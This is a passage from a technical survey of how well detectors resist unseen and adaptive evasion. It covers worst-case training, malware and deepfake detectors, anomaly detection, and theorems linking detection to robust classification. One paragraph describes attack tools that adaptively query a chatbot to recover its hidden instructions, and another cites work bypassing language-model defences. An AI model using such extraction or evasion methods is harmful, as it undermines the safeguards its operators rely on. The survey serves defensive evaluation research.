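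Measuring a low false-positive rate also takes many innocent inputs. If a detector raises no false alarms on $n$ innocent inputs, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence). Supporting a claim of less than 1% therefore takes at least 300 innocent inputs, and more if there are any false alarms. The percentages in the stricter test by Ben Hmida and colleagues are exactly what 30 clean and 30 altered images per attack would produce (their lowest true-positive rate, 93.33%, is 28 out of 30). If that was the sample size, one false alarm would be a rate of 3.3%, and no false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 10%. Their figures for detection at a 1% false-positive rate are weak evidence. Nayan and colleagues' held-out test had about 1,000 innocent clusters for each missing method, enough to put the rate below roughly 0.3% for innocent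 clusters of that kind.

### Why an adaptive attack is a harder test

These held-out tests use attacks that nobody designed to beat the detectors being tested, so an attack gets past a detector only by luck. In an adaptive attack, by contrast, the tester looks for the alteration the detector handles worst.

In the notation used earlier for the two training aims, a held-out test measures the loss $\ell(f(a_j(x)), y)$ for a few strategies $a_j$ that somebody chose in advance. An adaptive attack tries to reach

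$$\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell\big(f(x'),\,y\big)$$

for this particular detector $f$, where $N(x)$ is the threat set. If the threat set includes the held-out strategies, the maximum is at least as large as the loss from any of them. But a real attack is a search, and it may stop well short of the maximum. If it succeeds, the detector has a weakness. If it fails, the detector may be strong or the search may have been poor. One sign of a poor search is that an ordinary, ready-made attack does better.

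The word "adaptive" can also mean something weaker. Nayan and colleagues put AdvGuard between a chatbot and two attack tools that revise their queries in response to the chatbot's answers and refusals. Without a defence, the tools scored between 0.73 and 0.95 for recovering the hidden instructions word for word, depending on the tool and the chatbot. With AdvGuard, they scored at most 0.01. This is a better test than replaying old queries, but the tools were not designed around the way AdvGuard links queries. Nayan and colleagues argue that an evader who knew about this linking would need many more queries and make slower progress, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Ben Hmida and colleagues say they have not tried attacks that aim to fool both the classifier and the detector.

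Published defences have often failed adaptive tests by outsiders, which is a good reason to insist on such tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them, although the makers had attempted adaptive tests of their own. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defences for language models and easily got past most of them, including many whose makers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Both sets included detectors. An adaptive test by a detector's own makers is therefore only weak evidence that it works, and a determined outsider's failure to beat it is stronger evidence.

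Held-out tests are still worth running. Many evaders never study the detector and use whatever tool is available, and a held-out test estimates how well the detector will handle a new tool of this kind. It is also easier to repeat in the same way for several designs, whereas the result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill, effort and access. A tester who knows every detail of the detector may find weaknesses that a real evader never would. Makers can also train the detector on a successful attack once they learn of it, so the fairest adaptive tests run for several rounds. Researchers have tested detectors of hidden AI training this way.

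### A checklist for claims about unseen strategies

- **Held-out families:** Did the developers leave whole families out of every stage of the design, and do those families differ in the features the detector uses? Different names, or different tools that produce similar inputs, are not enough.
- **Adaptive testing:** Did someone who knew how the detector works try hard to beat it, preferably someone other than its makers?
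- **Threshold:** Did the developers fix one threshold before the test, at a false-positive rate an operator could accept, and check that rate on enough new innocent inputs, including some that people had edited for innocent reasons?
- **Worst case:** Do the results include the true-positive rate for the worst family at that threshold, as well as the mean?

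## Does training against the worst case carry over to unseen strategies?

An adaptive attack searches for the alteration that a finished detector handles worst. Worst-case training runs the same kind of search during training and trains the detector to handle the alterations it finds. Results so far suggest that this helps against evaders who find cleverer ways to use alterations in the threat set, but helps much less, and sometimes hardly at all, against alterations outside the set.

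### How worst-case training works

Worst-case training minimises the average loss after the most damaging alteration in the threat set $N(x)$. This is harder than ordinary training because the most damaging alteration depends on the detector's current settings $w$. The usual algorithm therefore alternates between finding that alteration for the current $w$ and updating $w$ to reduce the resulting loss.

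1. The inner search takes a small batch of examples and looks, for each input $x$, for an altered version $x'$ in the threat set that gives the current detector a high loss.
2. The outer update adjusts $w$ slightly to reduce the loss on these altered versions. The process then starts again with a new batch.

For images, the inner search usually takes a series of small steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{N(x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_w(x^{(t)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

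The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows whether making a pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. Each step moves every pixel by $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi$ brings the result back into the threat set if it falls outside. Researchers call this projected gradient descent (PGD) and also use it as a standard attack for testing.

The inner search is harder with programs because a program either calls a particular function or doesn't, which rules out small adjustments, and the altered program still has to run. The search has to choose from a list of permitted changes instead.

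In both cases the search may fail to find the true maximum, as an adaptive attack may. The training loss then understates the real worst-case loss.

### When the evader can delete words

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, studied a case where the inner search has an exact answer. Their detector is linear, so it adds up a contribution $w_i x_i$ from each feature and flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold $b$. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a target and $-1$ for an innocent input. The *margin* is

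$$m = y\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i - b\Big)$$

It is positive when the detector is right, and its size shows how far the input is from the threshold. Now suppose the evader can delete up to $K$ features, which sets their values to zero. Deleting feature $i$ lowers the margin by $y\,w_i x_i$, so the most damaging choice is to delete the $K$ features that help the detector most:

$$m_K = m - \big(\text{the sum of the } K \text{ largest positive values of } y\,w_i x_i\big)$$

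For example, two filters, each with a threshold of 4, might check a spam message that contains four suspicious words. One filter relies mainly on the first word, and the other treats all four alike.

| Weights | Margin, nothing deleted | One word deleted | Two words deleted | Three words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

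The filters are equally confident about the original message, but the spammer can beat the first by deleting one word and has to delete three to beat the second. Ordinary training may well produce the first filter if the first word is the most reliable sign of spam. Worst-case training pushes towards the second because, for a fixed total weight, the $K$ heaviest words have the smallest combined weight when all the weights are equal.

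Spreading the weights is one way worst-case training can reduce accuracy on ordinary data. An innocent message that contains two of the weaker words scores 2 on the first filter, which passes it, and 5 on the second, which flags it.

The example also shows that a filter trained against deletions can still be vulnerable to added words. Suppose both filters give words typical of legitimate mail a weight of −4, and the spammer adds two of them instead of deleting anything. Both scores fall from 10 to 2, and both filters miss the message. For a spam message, the formula includes only words already in the message, so training against deletions doesn't limit the damage from additions.

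### Three ways to widen the threat set

An obvious response is to put more alterations into the threat set. Researchers working on image classifiers have tried this in several ways.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, combined several types of attack. If each type has its own threat set $N_1(x), \dots, N_n(x)$, training can minimise either the average of the worst losses or the largest of them:

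$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in N_i(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{i}\,\max_{x'\in N_i(x)}\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

The second version is worst-case training on all the sets merged into one. They found that the resulting models were less robust to each attack than models trained on that attack alone. The merged set also contains only known attacks, so it protects against a new type only if that type resembles one already included.

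Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced a list of named attacks with a measure of similarity. Their threat set contains every image that looks close enough to the original, judged by comparing a neural network's internal responses to the two images. This covers small pixel changes, slight warping and changes of colour. Dai and colleagues point out that the set contains a large part of the attacks used to test the defence, so those attacks were less new to it than they might seem.

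Enlarging such a set can help a classifier withstand more attacks but make it less accurate on unaltered images. In results that Dai and colleagues reproduce, a classifier trained with a smaller perceptual limit correctly classified 86.6% of unaltered images but withstood all four attack types on only 2.1%. Doubling the limit raised robustness to all four attacks to 27.8% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 71.6%.

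Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the search inside the network. If $h$ is the part that turns an input into internal activations and $g$ is the part that turns these into a verdict, training minimises

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a change to the activations. The hope is that many different alterations of the input end up producing similar changes inside the network, so that nobody has to know what the alterations look like. In their tests on images and text, this usually gave more robustness to new attacks than altering the inputs did, along with better performance on unaltered data. One drawback is that some changes to the activations may not correspond to any real input, so training can spend effort on attacks that no evader could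 carry out.

### Testing image classifiers on held-out attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark called ImageNet-UA to measure how far training against the worst case carries over to unseen attacks. They trained 48 classifiers against eight types of attack. The benchmark scores classifiers on six types that developers are supposed to leave out of training. One limits the total change across all pixels, and the others warp the image, alter its compressed form, or add fog, snow or a striped texture. An optimiser adjusts each attack to fool the classifier.

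The score compares a classifier's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. It covers six strengths of each attack, and the benchmark averages it over the six attack types. A score of 100 means the classifier does as well against unseen attacks as classifiers trained on those attacks.

Undefended classifiers scored 14.0. Training on a single attack closed a good part of the gap, with a best score of 50.7 for an attack that limits the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. One held-out attack closely resembles this training attack, but robustness also improved substantially against three less similar ones: warping, snow and the striped texture. It didn't improve much against fog. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.7% to 76.8%.

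For classifiers trained on a more familiar attack, which limits the change to each pixel, raising the limit from 4 to 16 brightness levels increased the score against that same attack from 72.1 to 89.1. But the average score on the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5, and at 32 levels it fell to 31.8. Kang and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had begun to fit the training attack at the expense of performance on other attacks.

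Training on whichever of the two attacks did more damage raised the best held-out score only from 50.7 to 50.9 and took twice as much computing. Training on a mixture that also included a warping attack gave less protection against warping than training on warping alone.

AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of harmless image edits without any inner search, raised the held-out score of one standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. That score is well short of 50.7, but the gain suggests that some of the benefit comes from variety in training alone. Later versions of ImageNet-UA include many more types of attack, which makes it harder to score well by accident.

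### When does robustness carry over?

Dai and colleagues derived a condition under which training on one threat set protects against a larger one. Call the training set $S$ and the evader's set $T$, and split the classifier into a feature extractor $h$ and a final part $g$. They define the *variation* of the features over a threat set $N$ as

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert$$

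In words, take the two alterations of each input that push its features furthest apart, and average that distance over all inputs. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the expected worst-case losses for the two sets, then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change when the classifier's output changes, and $\sigma$ limits how fast the output can change when the features do. If no alteration in $T$ moves the features far, the extra loss from the unforeseen part of $T$ must be small.

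The trouble is that the makers don't know $T$ and can't measure $V(h,T)$. They can measure $V(h,S)$. So the guarantee needs a link between the two, called an expansion function, which is an increasing function $s$ with

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)\quad\text{for every allowed } h$$

and with $s(v)$ shrinking to zero as $v$ does. If such a function exists, makers can protect against $T$ by keeping the features steady over $S$, without knowing what $T$ contains.

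In the earlier example of grainy and blurred photographs, suppose the extractor computes $h = a\,g + c\,b$ from graininess $g$ and blurring $b$, and the evader can change either one by up to 4 units. If training only changes graininess, an extractor with $a=0$ and $c=1$ has a variation of 0 over the training set and 8 over the evader's set. No expansion function maps 0 to 8, so there is no guarantee, however large the changes in graininess were.

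If training can change either feature, but only by up to 0.1, the variation is $0.2\max(|a|,|c|)$ over the training set and $8\max(|a|,|c|)$ over the evader's set, so $s(v)=40v$ works for every choice of $a$ and $c$. Small changes to every feature during training therefore support a guarantee that large changes to one feature do not. However, this guarantee may be too weak to be useful, because it allows 40 times as much variation over the evader's set as over the training set.

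Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for linear extractors that don't magnify some directions enormously more than others, when both threat sets limit the size of pixel changes. For neural networks they have only measurements, in which a straight line with a fairly shallow slope bounded the variation over larger sets of pixel changes by the variation over smaller ones, across hundreds of trained networks. They didn't plot this relationship for warping or recolouring, and they acknowledge that the bounds can be loose.

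They also penalized variation over $S$ in the training loss. For a small network trained on the single-pixel limit, the share of images classified correctly under every attack in a varied test rose from 2.5% to 12.6%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. The penalty worked better with the smaller of the two perceptual threat sets. There, the share correct under every attack rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. Even so, about three-quarters of the images were still misclassified under at least one attack.

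### Hardening malware detectors

The systems in those studies classify images as, for example, dogs or lorries. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied worst-case training to seven Android malware detectors, ranging from linear classifiers to neural networks. Its evader disguises a malicious app by inserting code fragments from harmless apps. The fragments only add features, so the malware keeps working.

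They compared two inner searches that choose from the same fragments. The greedy search treats each app separately and picks the fragments that contribute most to making it look harmless. The other search uses reinforcement learning to train a general policy, a rule for choosing the next fragment based on the app's current features. The policy is rewarded whenever the detector rates the app as less likely to be malicious.

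In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new policy against the current detector, added every disguised app that evaded detection to the training data, and retrained the detector. They included apps that evaded detection while the policy was still being trained, so the training data contained many different disguises of the same app. After about five rounds, new disguises began to run out, and the researchers had to double the policy's training time every five rounds to keep finding more.

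They then gave both attackers full access to the finished detectors. The table shows averages over the seven detectors. The last column gives the F1 score on unaltered apps in the first month after training. Without hardening, that score was 80.4.

| Search used in training | Malware that evaded, greedy attack | Malware that evaded, learned attack | F1 on unaltered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 35.6% | 62.4% | 77.3 |
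| Learned | 16.3% | 9.9% | 74.8 |

Each type of hardened detector was tested against one attack it had not trained on. The detectors hardened with the learned search missed 16.3% of malware disguised by the greedy attack, while those hardened with the greedy search missed 62.4% of malware disguised by the learned attack.

The averages hide large differences between detectors, though. Against the greedy attack, nearly all the advantage of learned hardening came from the two linear detectors. One of these missed 100% of the disguised malware after greedy hardening, even though it had trained on that attack, and 10.1% after learned hardening. For the other five detectors, the two methods were almost equal, with average miss rates of 20% and 19%. Greedy hardening did much worse against the learned attack, which evaded three of those five detectors more than 75% of the time.

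McFadden and colleagues attribute the benefit to the variety of the disguises. The greedy search keeps returning to the same small group of fragments, so the detector learns to discount those and little else. This is plausible and fits the word-deletion example, where a detector prepared for one kind of change can still rely heavily on something else. But the learned search is also the stronger attack, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of strength.

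Hardening the detectors lowered their F1 scores on unaltered apps by an average of 5.6 points. One linear detector dropped from 78.7 to 60.8, while one of the neural networks improved slightly. F1 combines missed malware and false flags in one score, so these figures don't show how many more harmless apps the hardened detectors would block.

The results above concern new ways of using familiar fragments. McFadden and colleagues also tested new fragments by hardening the detectors with half of the collection and then giving the attacker more and more of the other half. Against detectors hardened with the learned search, the learned attack's evasion rate rose from 8.7% with only the training fragments to 91.3% with the full collection. Against detectors hardened with the greedy search, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

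That is close to a total loss of protection, and the evader didn't need a new strategy family to cause it. The additional fragments were also code taken from harmless apps. The condition in the previous section may explain the result. If none of the fragments available in training affects certain features, nothing stops the detector from relying on those features, and the first fragment that does affect them can do great damage. McFadden and colleagues conclude that hardening has to continue as evaders acquire new means.

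### Robust video detection: the encoder or the training?

*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors of AI-generated political video. The benchmark has 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, protests and legislatures. An attacker may change each pixel by up to 1, 2 or 4 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which is hard to see. The attacker's goal is either to hide a fake or to make a detector flag real footage, which the paper calls framing.

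Cakiroglu and colleagues built their own detector, Tau-Anchor, on an *encoder*, a large network that turns each frame into a list of numbers. They took an encoder that other researchers had already trained on attacked images and trained its last few layers further on video clips. The inner search in this training starts from a random change and takes only one step. It makes fakes look real and real clips look fake.

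They describe robustness with the same kind of subtraction as in the word-deletion example. The *reach* of an attack is the furthest it can move a clip's score towards the threshold. A fake stays flagged if its margin above the threshold is at least as large as the reach. Training can therefore shrink the reach or enlarge the margin. To enlarge the margin, Tau-Anchor's loss includes an extra term that pushes attacked fakes further above the threshold the detector will use in deployment.

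Without an attack, Tau-Anchor had an AUROC of 0.941 and flagged 77.9% of fakes at a false-positive rate of 5%. It still flagged 66.8% under 2-level attacks and 58.5% under 4-level attacks. The published detectors not designed to resist attacks flagged at most 4.5% after single-level changes. When the attacker altered real clips by 4 levels to make them look fake, Tau-Anchor's false-positive rate in that test rose from 8% to 22%.

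Cakiroglu and colleagues set the 5% threshold using real clips from the benchmark, which an operator could not do for footage that has yet to arrive. On this benchmark, the choice made little difference to Tau-Anchor, which flagged 6.4% of the real clips at the threshold chosen in training. It did worse on a separate collection of official statements and fakes, where its AUROC was 0.715, although the published detectors reached at most 0.462.

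The encoder accounts for essentially all of the difference in robustness between two simple detectors. Both put a linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder of the same design, and neither classifier had trained on attacked video. One used the ordinary encoder, and the other used a version that earlier researchers had trained on attacked images. They caught similar shares of unattacked fakes, 36% and 39%. Under attack at 2 levels, the detector with the ordinary encoder caught nothing, while the other still caught up to 29%.

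The next table breaks Tau-Anchor down into its parts. The figures differ slightly from those above because they come from a smaller set of attacked clips.

| Detector, all with the same robust encoder | Fakes flagged, no attack | Fakes flagged, 2 levels | Fakes flagged, 4 levels | Real clips flagged after framing, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen, linear classifier on top | 18% | 13% | 11% | 10% |
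| Further training, standard worst-case loss | 75% | 69% | 55% | 24% |
| Tau-Anchor without the margin term | 76% | 67% | 55% | 26% |
| Tau-Anchor with attacks on fakes only | 79% | 71% | 56% | 27% |
| Tau-Anchor | 78% | 69% | 59% | 21% |

The frozen encoder kept most of its detections under attack but made few to begin with. Further training on video quadrupled the number of fakes it caught without reducing its robustness. The margin term made a modest difference, mainly at 4 levels and for fakes that were already close to the threshold. Attacking only the fakes during training slightly improved detection when there was no attack, but left real footage easier to pass off as fake.

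Every version that received further training on video also trained on attacks, so these comparisons don't show how much of the improvement from further training required attacked clips. They also show no drop in performance on ordinary data. On a general collection of generated video, Tau-Anchor caught 93.5% of unattacked fakes, compared with 93.0% for the best published unprotected detector, but the two use different encoders.

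The encoder's robustness came from training on attacked images, and it carried over to a new task, where it protected a detector of political video. However, the alterations were much the same throughout. Cakiroglu and colleagues used three attack algorithms, one of which needs only the detector's scores, but all three look for small changes to pixels. Searching the same threat set with a different algorithm tests whether the first search was good enough. Tau-Anchor passed this test, since the other two algorithms found only one successful evasion that PGD had missed in 196 attacked fakes.

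One test went beyond the training threat set. The attacker changed only three frames of a clip, by up to 32 levels each, in the hope of shifting the average over all 11 frames. This succeeded on 8% of the attacked clips from the general collection. The result is encouraging, but the attack still only changes pixel values, and an evader who can edit a video freely has many other options.

### Does a wider range of attacks help?

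McFadden and colleagues found that varied attacks made better training data. Rullo (2026) argues in *Phantomware* that combining different attacks is not enough to make a malware detector robust to unknown future variants. His main evidence is a study by Li and Li (2020), who trained a detector on the strongest of several attacks at each step. Rullo reads their results as showing that a greater variety of attacks did not make the detector robust to a broader range of malware.

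Rullo's own experiments address a slightly different problem, detecting malware early in a campaign. For each of 57 groups of related Windows malware, he gave a detector only five examples from the group and tested it on the group's ten most recent programs. The detector missed 10.5% of these programs overall, and at least one in 23 of the groups.

His remedy, Phantomware, creates artificial training data by taking the network's activations for harmless programs, moving them towards those of the new malware and labelling the result malicious. The detector's final layer then trains on 50 of these artificial points and real examples, while the rest of the network stays frozen. The method resembles latent adversarial training but does not search for the most damaging change. Detection rose from 89% to 98%, but the false-positive rate also rose, from below 1% to between 1% and 8% depending on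 the group. The original detector might therefore have achieved much of the same gain with a lower threshold.

For comparison, Rullo disguised the five examples with 11 existing attacks and trained the final layer on the disguised programs that got through. The combined training did about as well as Phantomware for most groups, with false-positive rates above 10% for three of them. For one group, training on five programs from one attack raised the number of test programs caught from one to all ten. Training on 49 programs from another attack raised it only to four, as did merging three of the less useful attacks.

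He attributes this to how far the disguised programs spread out in the network's activations. The useful attacks produced programs far from the original examples, while the 49 programs were bunched together. Each group had only ten test programs, so the numbers are uncertain, but his explanation is close to the one McFadden and colleagues give for why greedy hardening failed. According to both, adding an attack helps only if the examples it produces differ from what the detector has already seen, in the features the detector uses.

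The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, and several differences between the experiments might account for what remains.

The kind of test best explains why the results differ. McFadden and colleagues' favourable result came from a new search through the same code fragments. When they introduced new fragments, the benefit of varied training shrank from 41 percentage points to 5, and the learned attack beat both kinds of hardening over 90% of the time. This is roughly what Rullo would predict.

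It also matters whether the new malware comes from an attack algorithm or from real malware authors, who may rewrite a program completely. McFadden and colleagues tested the hardened detectors, without updating them, on unaltered apps from the following three years. Varied hardening raised the average F1 over that period from 26.7 to 29.5. This small gain on a very poor score gives little reason to expect that training on artificial disguises will prepare detectors for real changes in malware.

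Scarce data may explain why Rullo's attacks were so unreliable, since five programs is a small sample. Together, the 11 attacks produced between two and 155 disguised programs per group. But scarce data can't explain why robustness collapsed in McFadden and colleagues' test with new fragments, because their detectors were trained on a large collection of malware.

The Android experiment weakens the frozen network as an explanation for Rullo's results. Training only the last layer, as Rullo did, can move the boundary but can't create new features. The linear detectors in the Android experiment had the same limit, yet they gained more from the learned search than most of the other detectors. For one of them, the learned attack's success rate was 99.9% after greedy hardening and 9.8% after learned hardening.

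Neither experiment isolated the effect of variety. A cleaner experiment would harden two copies of the same detector, using equal numbers of disguised programs from equally strong attacks. One copy would train on programs with similar feature values, and the other on programs whose feature values differ widely. The experiment would then test both copies at the same false-positive rate on code fragments that neither had seen.

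## Can a detector learn only what ordinary data look like?

An anomaly detector doesn't need the threat set that worst-case training requires. It flags whatever differs from ordinary data, so in principle it can catch an attack that nobody anticipated.

### How an anomaly detector works

Building one takes four steps.

1. Collect ordinary data and choose the features $h(x)$ to measure on each input.
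2. Fit a model to these features. A simple model records their average $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
3. Score each new input by how badly it fits the model. For this simple model, the usual score is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$s(x)=\sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}$$

which gives more weight to a departure in a direction where ordinary data hardly vary. A model that assigns each input a probability $p$ can use $-\log p(h(x))$ instead, which is high for improbable inputs.

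4. Score some ordinary inputs kept aside for this purpose, and set the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them exceed it. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the 99th percentile of these scores.

None of these steps uses an example of an attack. In the earlier example of altered photographs, ordinary photographs lie between −0.5 and 0.5 on both graininess and blurring, so none is more than 0.71 from the centre. A detector that flags everything further out catches the grainy, blurred and unusually smooth photographs, whereas no single straight boundary could catch all three.

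The method assumes that evasive inputs look unusual in the features the detector measures, and that unusual inputs are rarely harmless. An attack that changed only colours would get past this detector, because it would not affect graininess or blurring. A harmless photograph taken at night may be as grainy as an altered one, and where attacks are rare, even a small share of unusual but harmless inputs can produce most of the flags.

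### Looking where ordinary images hardly vary

Summaries of images usually keep the directions in which images vary most, such as overall brightness. Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, did the opposite. They used principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated combinations of pixels and ranks them by how much they vary across ordinary images. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of ordinary images along direction $i$. If an alteration $\Delta x$ is independent of the image, it adds at most $\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$ to this variance, so

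$$\frac{\text{variance of altered images}}{\text{variance of ordinary images}}\;\le\;1+\frac{\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2}{\lambda_i}$$

An alteration of size 1 can raise the variance by at most 1% in a direction where ordinary images have a variance of 100, but can raise it 101-fold where their variance is 0.01. Cheng and colleagues therefore kept the 32 directions with the least variance, out of 3,072 for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10.

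However, this is an upper limit on how visible an alteration can be. An alteration that avoids those 32 directions doesn't show up in them at all. Cheng and colleagues found that altered images came much closer to the limit than images with random noise did, but the attack they used was not designed to avoid these directions.

Their second feature measures how sharply the classifier's loss curves around an image, because they expected attacks to push images into places where this curvature is unusual. They calculated it for the image and for several of the network's internal layers.

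An anomaly detector fitted to these features from clean images only had an overall AUROC of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and 0.897 on CIFAR-100 across eight attacks. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, its AUROC was 0.946, although the abstract of the workshop version of *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* gives 0.979. Cheng and colleagues report that, on most of the attacks, the detector performed comparably to detectors trained on altered images. The result was promising in 2022, but an AUROC near 0.95 does not determine how many attacks the detector would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

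### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already given reason to doubt that altered images have telltale properties. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, they got past all ten detectors they examined. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to altered images were not intrinsic.

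Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, ran this kind of test on a newer anomaly detector. The "teacher" is the image classifier that needs protection. Ten smaller networks, the "students", learn to reproduce the teacher's internal features on clean images. An attack has to change the teacher's features to change its answer, and the students have never seen such changes, so they should fail to reproduce them. The score adds two quantities,

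$$e=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\lVert S_n-T\rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=1}^{M}\lVert S_n-\bar S\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the teacher's output, $S_n$ is the output of student $n$, $\bar S$ is the students' average and $M$ is 10. The first measures how far the students are from the teacher, and the second how far they are from each other. Rojas put both on a common scale using clean images before adding them.

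Rojas first tested the detector against PGD, the standard step-by-step attack, and then against a version of PGD that took the detector into account. The second attack looks for an alteration that fools the classifier while keeping the anomaly score low. A weight balances these two aims, and he tried 12 values of it for each image. He counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier and its anomaly score stayed below the threshold that gave false positives on 10% of clean images.

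The table's columns for the standard attack give the true-positive rate averaged over false-positive rates from 0% to 20%, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255. Random guessing would score 10%. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Images | Standard attack caught, student–teacher | Standard attack caught, Mahalanobis | Success of detector-aware attack on student–teacher |
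|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% | None |
| SVHN | 92% | 78% | About 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44% | 84% | Very high |
| ImageNet | 12% | 77% | Very high |

The detector-aware attack also got past every other detector that Rojas tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On SVHN, it got past the other detectors almost every time, but the student–teacher detector did much better.

The pattern fits the first assumption. Digits and house numbers vary little, so a small alteration stands out. The photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet vary so much that the student–teacher score crossed the threshold only when the alterations were large enough to mislead the classifier often. The Mahalanobis detector was better at detecting the standard attack on these images, but for this test it had been trained on images altered by FGSM, the single-step version of PGD, so it was already tuned to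 a similar attack.

The result on MNIST is partly due to the classifier, which stayed 96% accurate when the standard attack could change pixels by 16 levels. The detector-aware attack could change them by about 25 levels. Rojas also used attack examples, made with FGSM, to choose which version of the trained students to keep, though he says the method doesn't require this.

The 20% on SVHN may also be too low, because the attack took 20 steps per attempt and had no random restarts. Rojas argues that a longer search would be impractical, since trying all 12 weights already took about 100 seconds per image. But an evader who needs to get only one image through could wait much longer.

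### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an altered image is closely tied to working out what it originally showed. A detector here is a classifier that can also refuse to answer when an input looks altered. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr turns any such detector into an ordinary classifier that always answers and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

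The new classifier handles a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$ as follows.

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image. (If there is none, guess.)

Suppose an evader made $\hat{x}$ by moving $x$ no further than $\epsilon/2$. The search must find something, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$, but

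$$d(x,x')\;\le\;d(x,\hat{x})+d(\hat{x},x')\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\;=\;\epsilon$$

so $x'$ is still within the distance at which the detector never gives a wrong label. The label is therefore correct.

A one-dimensional example shows where the half comes from. Suppose a picture of a cat sits at 0 on a line and a picture of a dog at 10. The detector labels anything between −1 and 1 "cat" and anything between 9 and 11 "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust at distance 8. If an evader moves the cat to 4, the detector rejects it, and the classifier searches within 4 units, from 0 to 8. The only accepted pictures in that range are cats, so the classifier is right. If the evader moves the cat to 6, the detector still rejects it, but the search runs from 2 to 10 and finds only dogs, so the classifier is wrong. Similarly, an error-correcting code can detect about twice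 as many errors as it can correct.

The new classifier fails on no larger a share of images than the detector does. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust at $\epsilon$, although that detector may reject more unaltered images.

This makes many published claims about detectors look doubtful. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to handle 75% of images correctly at a distance of 2.9. If that were true, a classifier could reach 75% at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier managed only 30%. Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of their makers had tested them only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several.

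The same calculation casts some doubt on Rojas's result for house numbers. The classifier got about 4% of unaltered images wrong, the detector wrongly flagged 10%, and the attack succeeded on about 20%, so at least 66% were handled correctly. If no attack could do better than 20%, a classifier could get 66% right when an evader can change each pixel by about 13 levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison got 44% right at that distance on CIFAR-10. House numbers are probably easier to classify, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a stronger attack would succeed more than 20% of the time.

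The theorem shows that a robust detector would be about as big an achievement as a classifier that withstands alterations half as large. It doesn't rule out robust detection. A good detector could exist without anyone being able to turn it into a practical classifier, because the theorem's classifier has to search every image within $\epsilon/2$, which is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr doubts that this computational obstacle explains the published claims. Adversarial training already makes classifiers fully robust on their own CIFAR-10 training images, which suggests that they lack data more than computing power, and turning a detector into a classifier requires no extra data.

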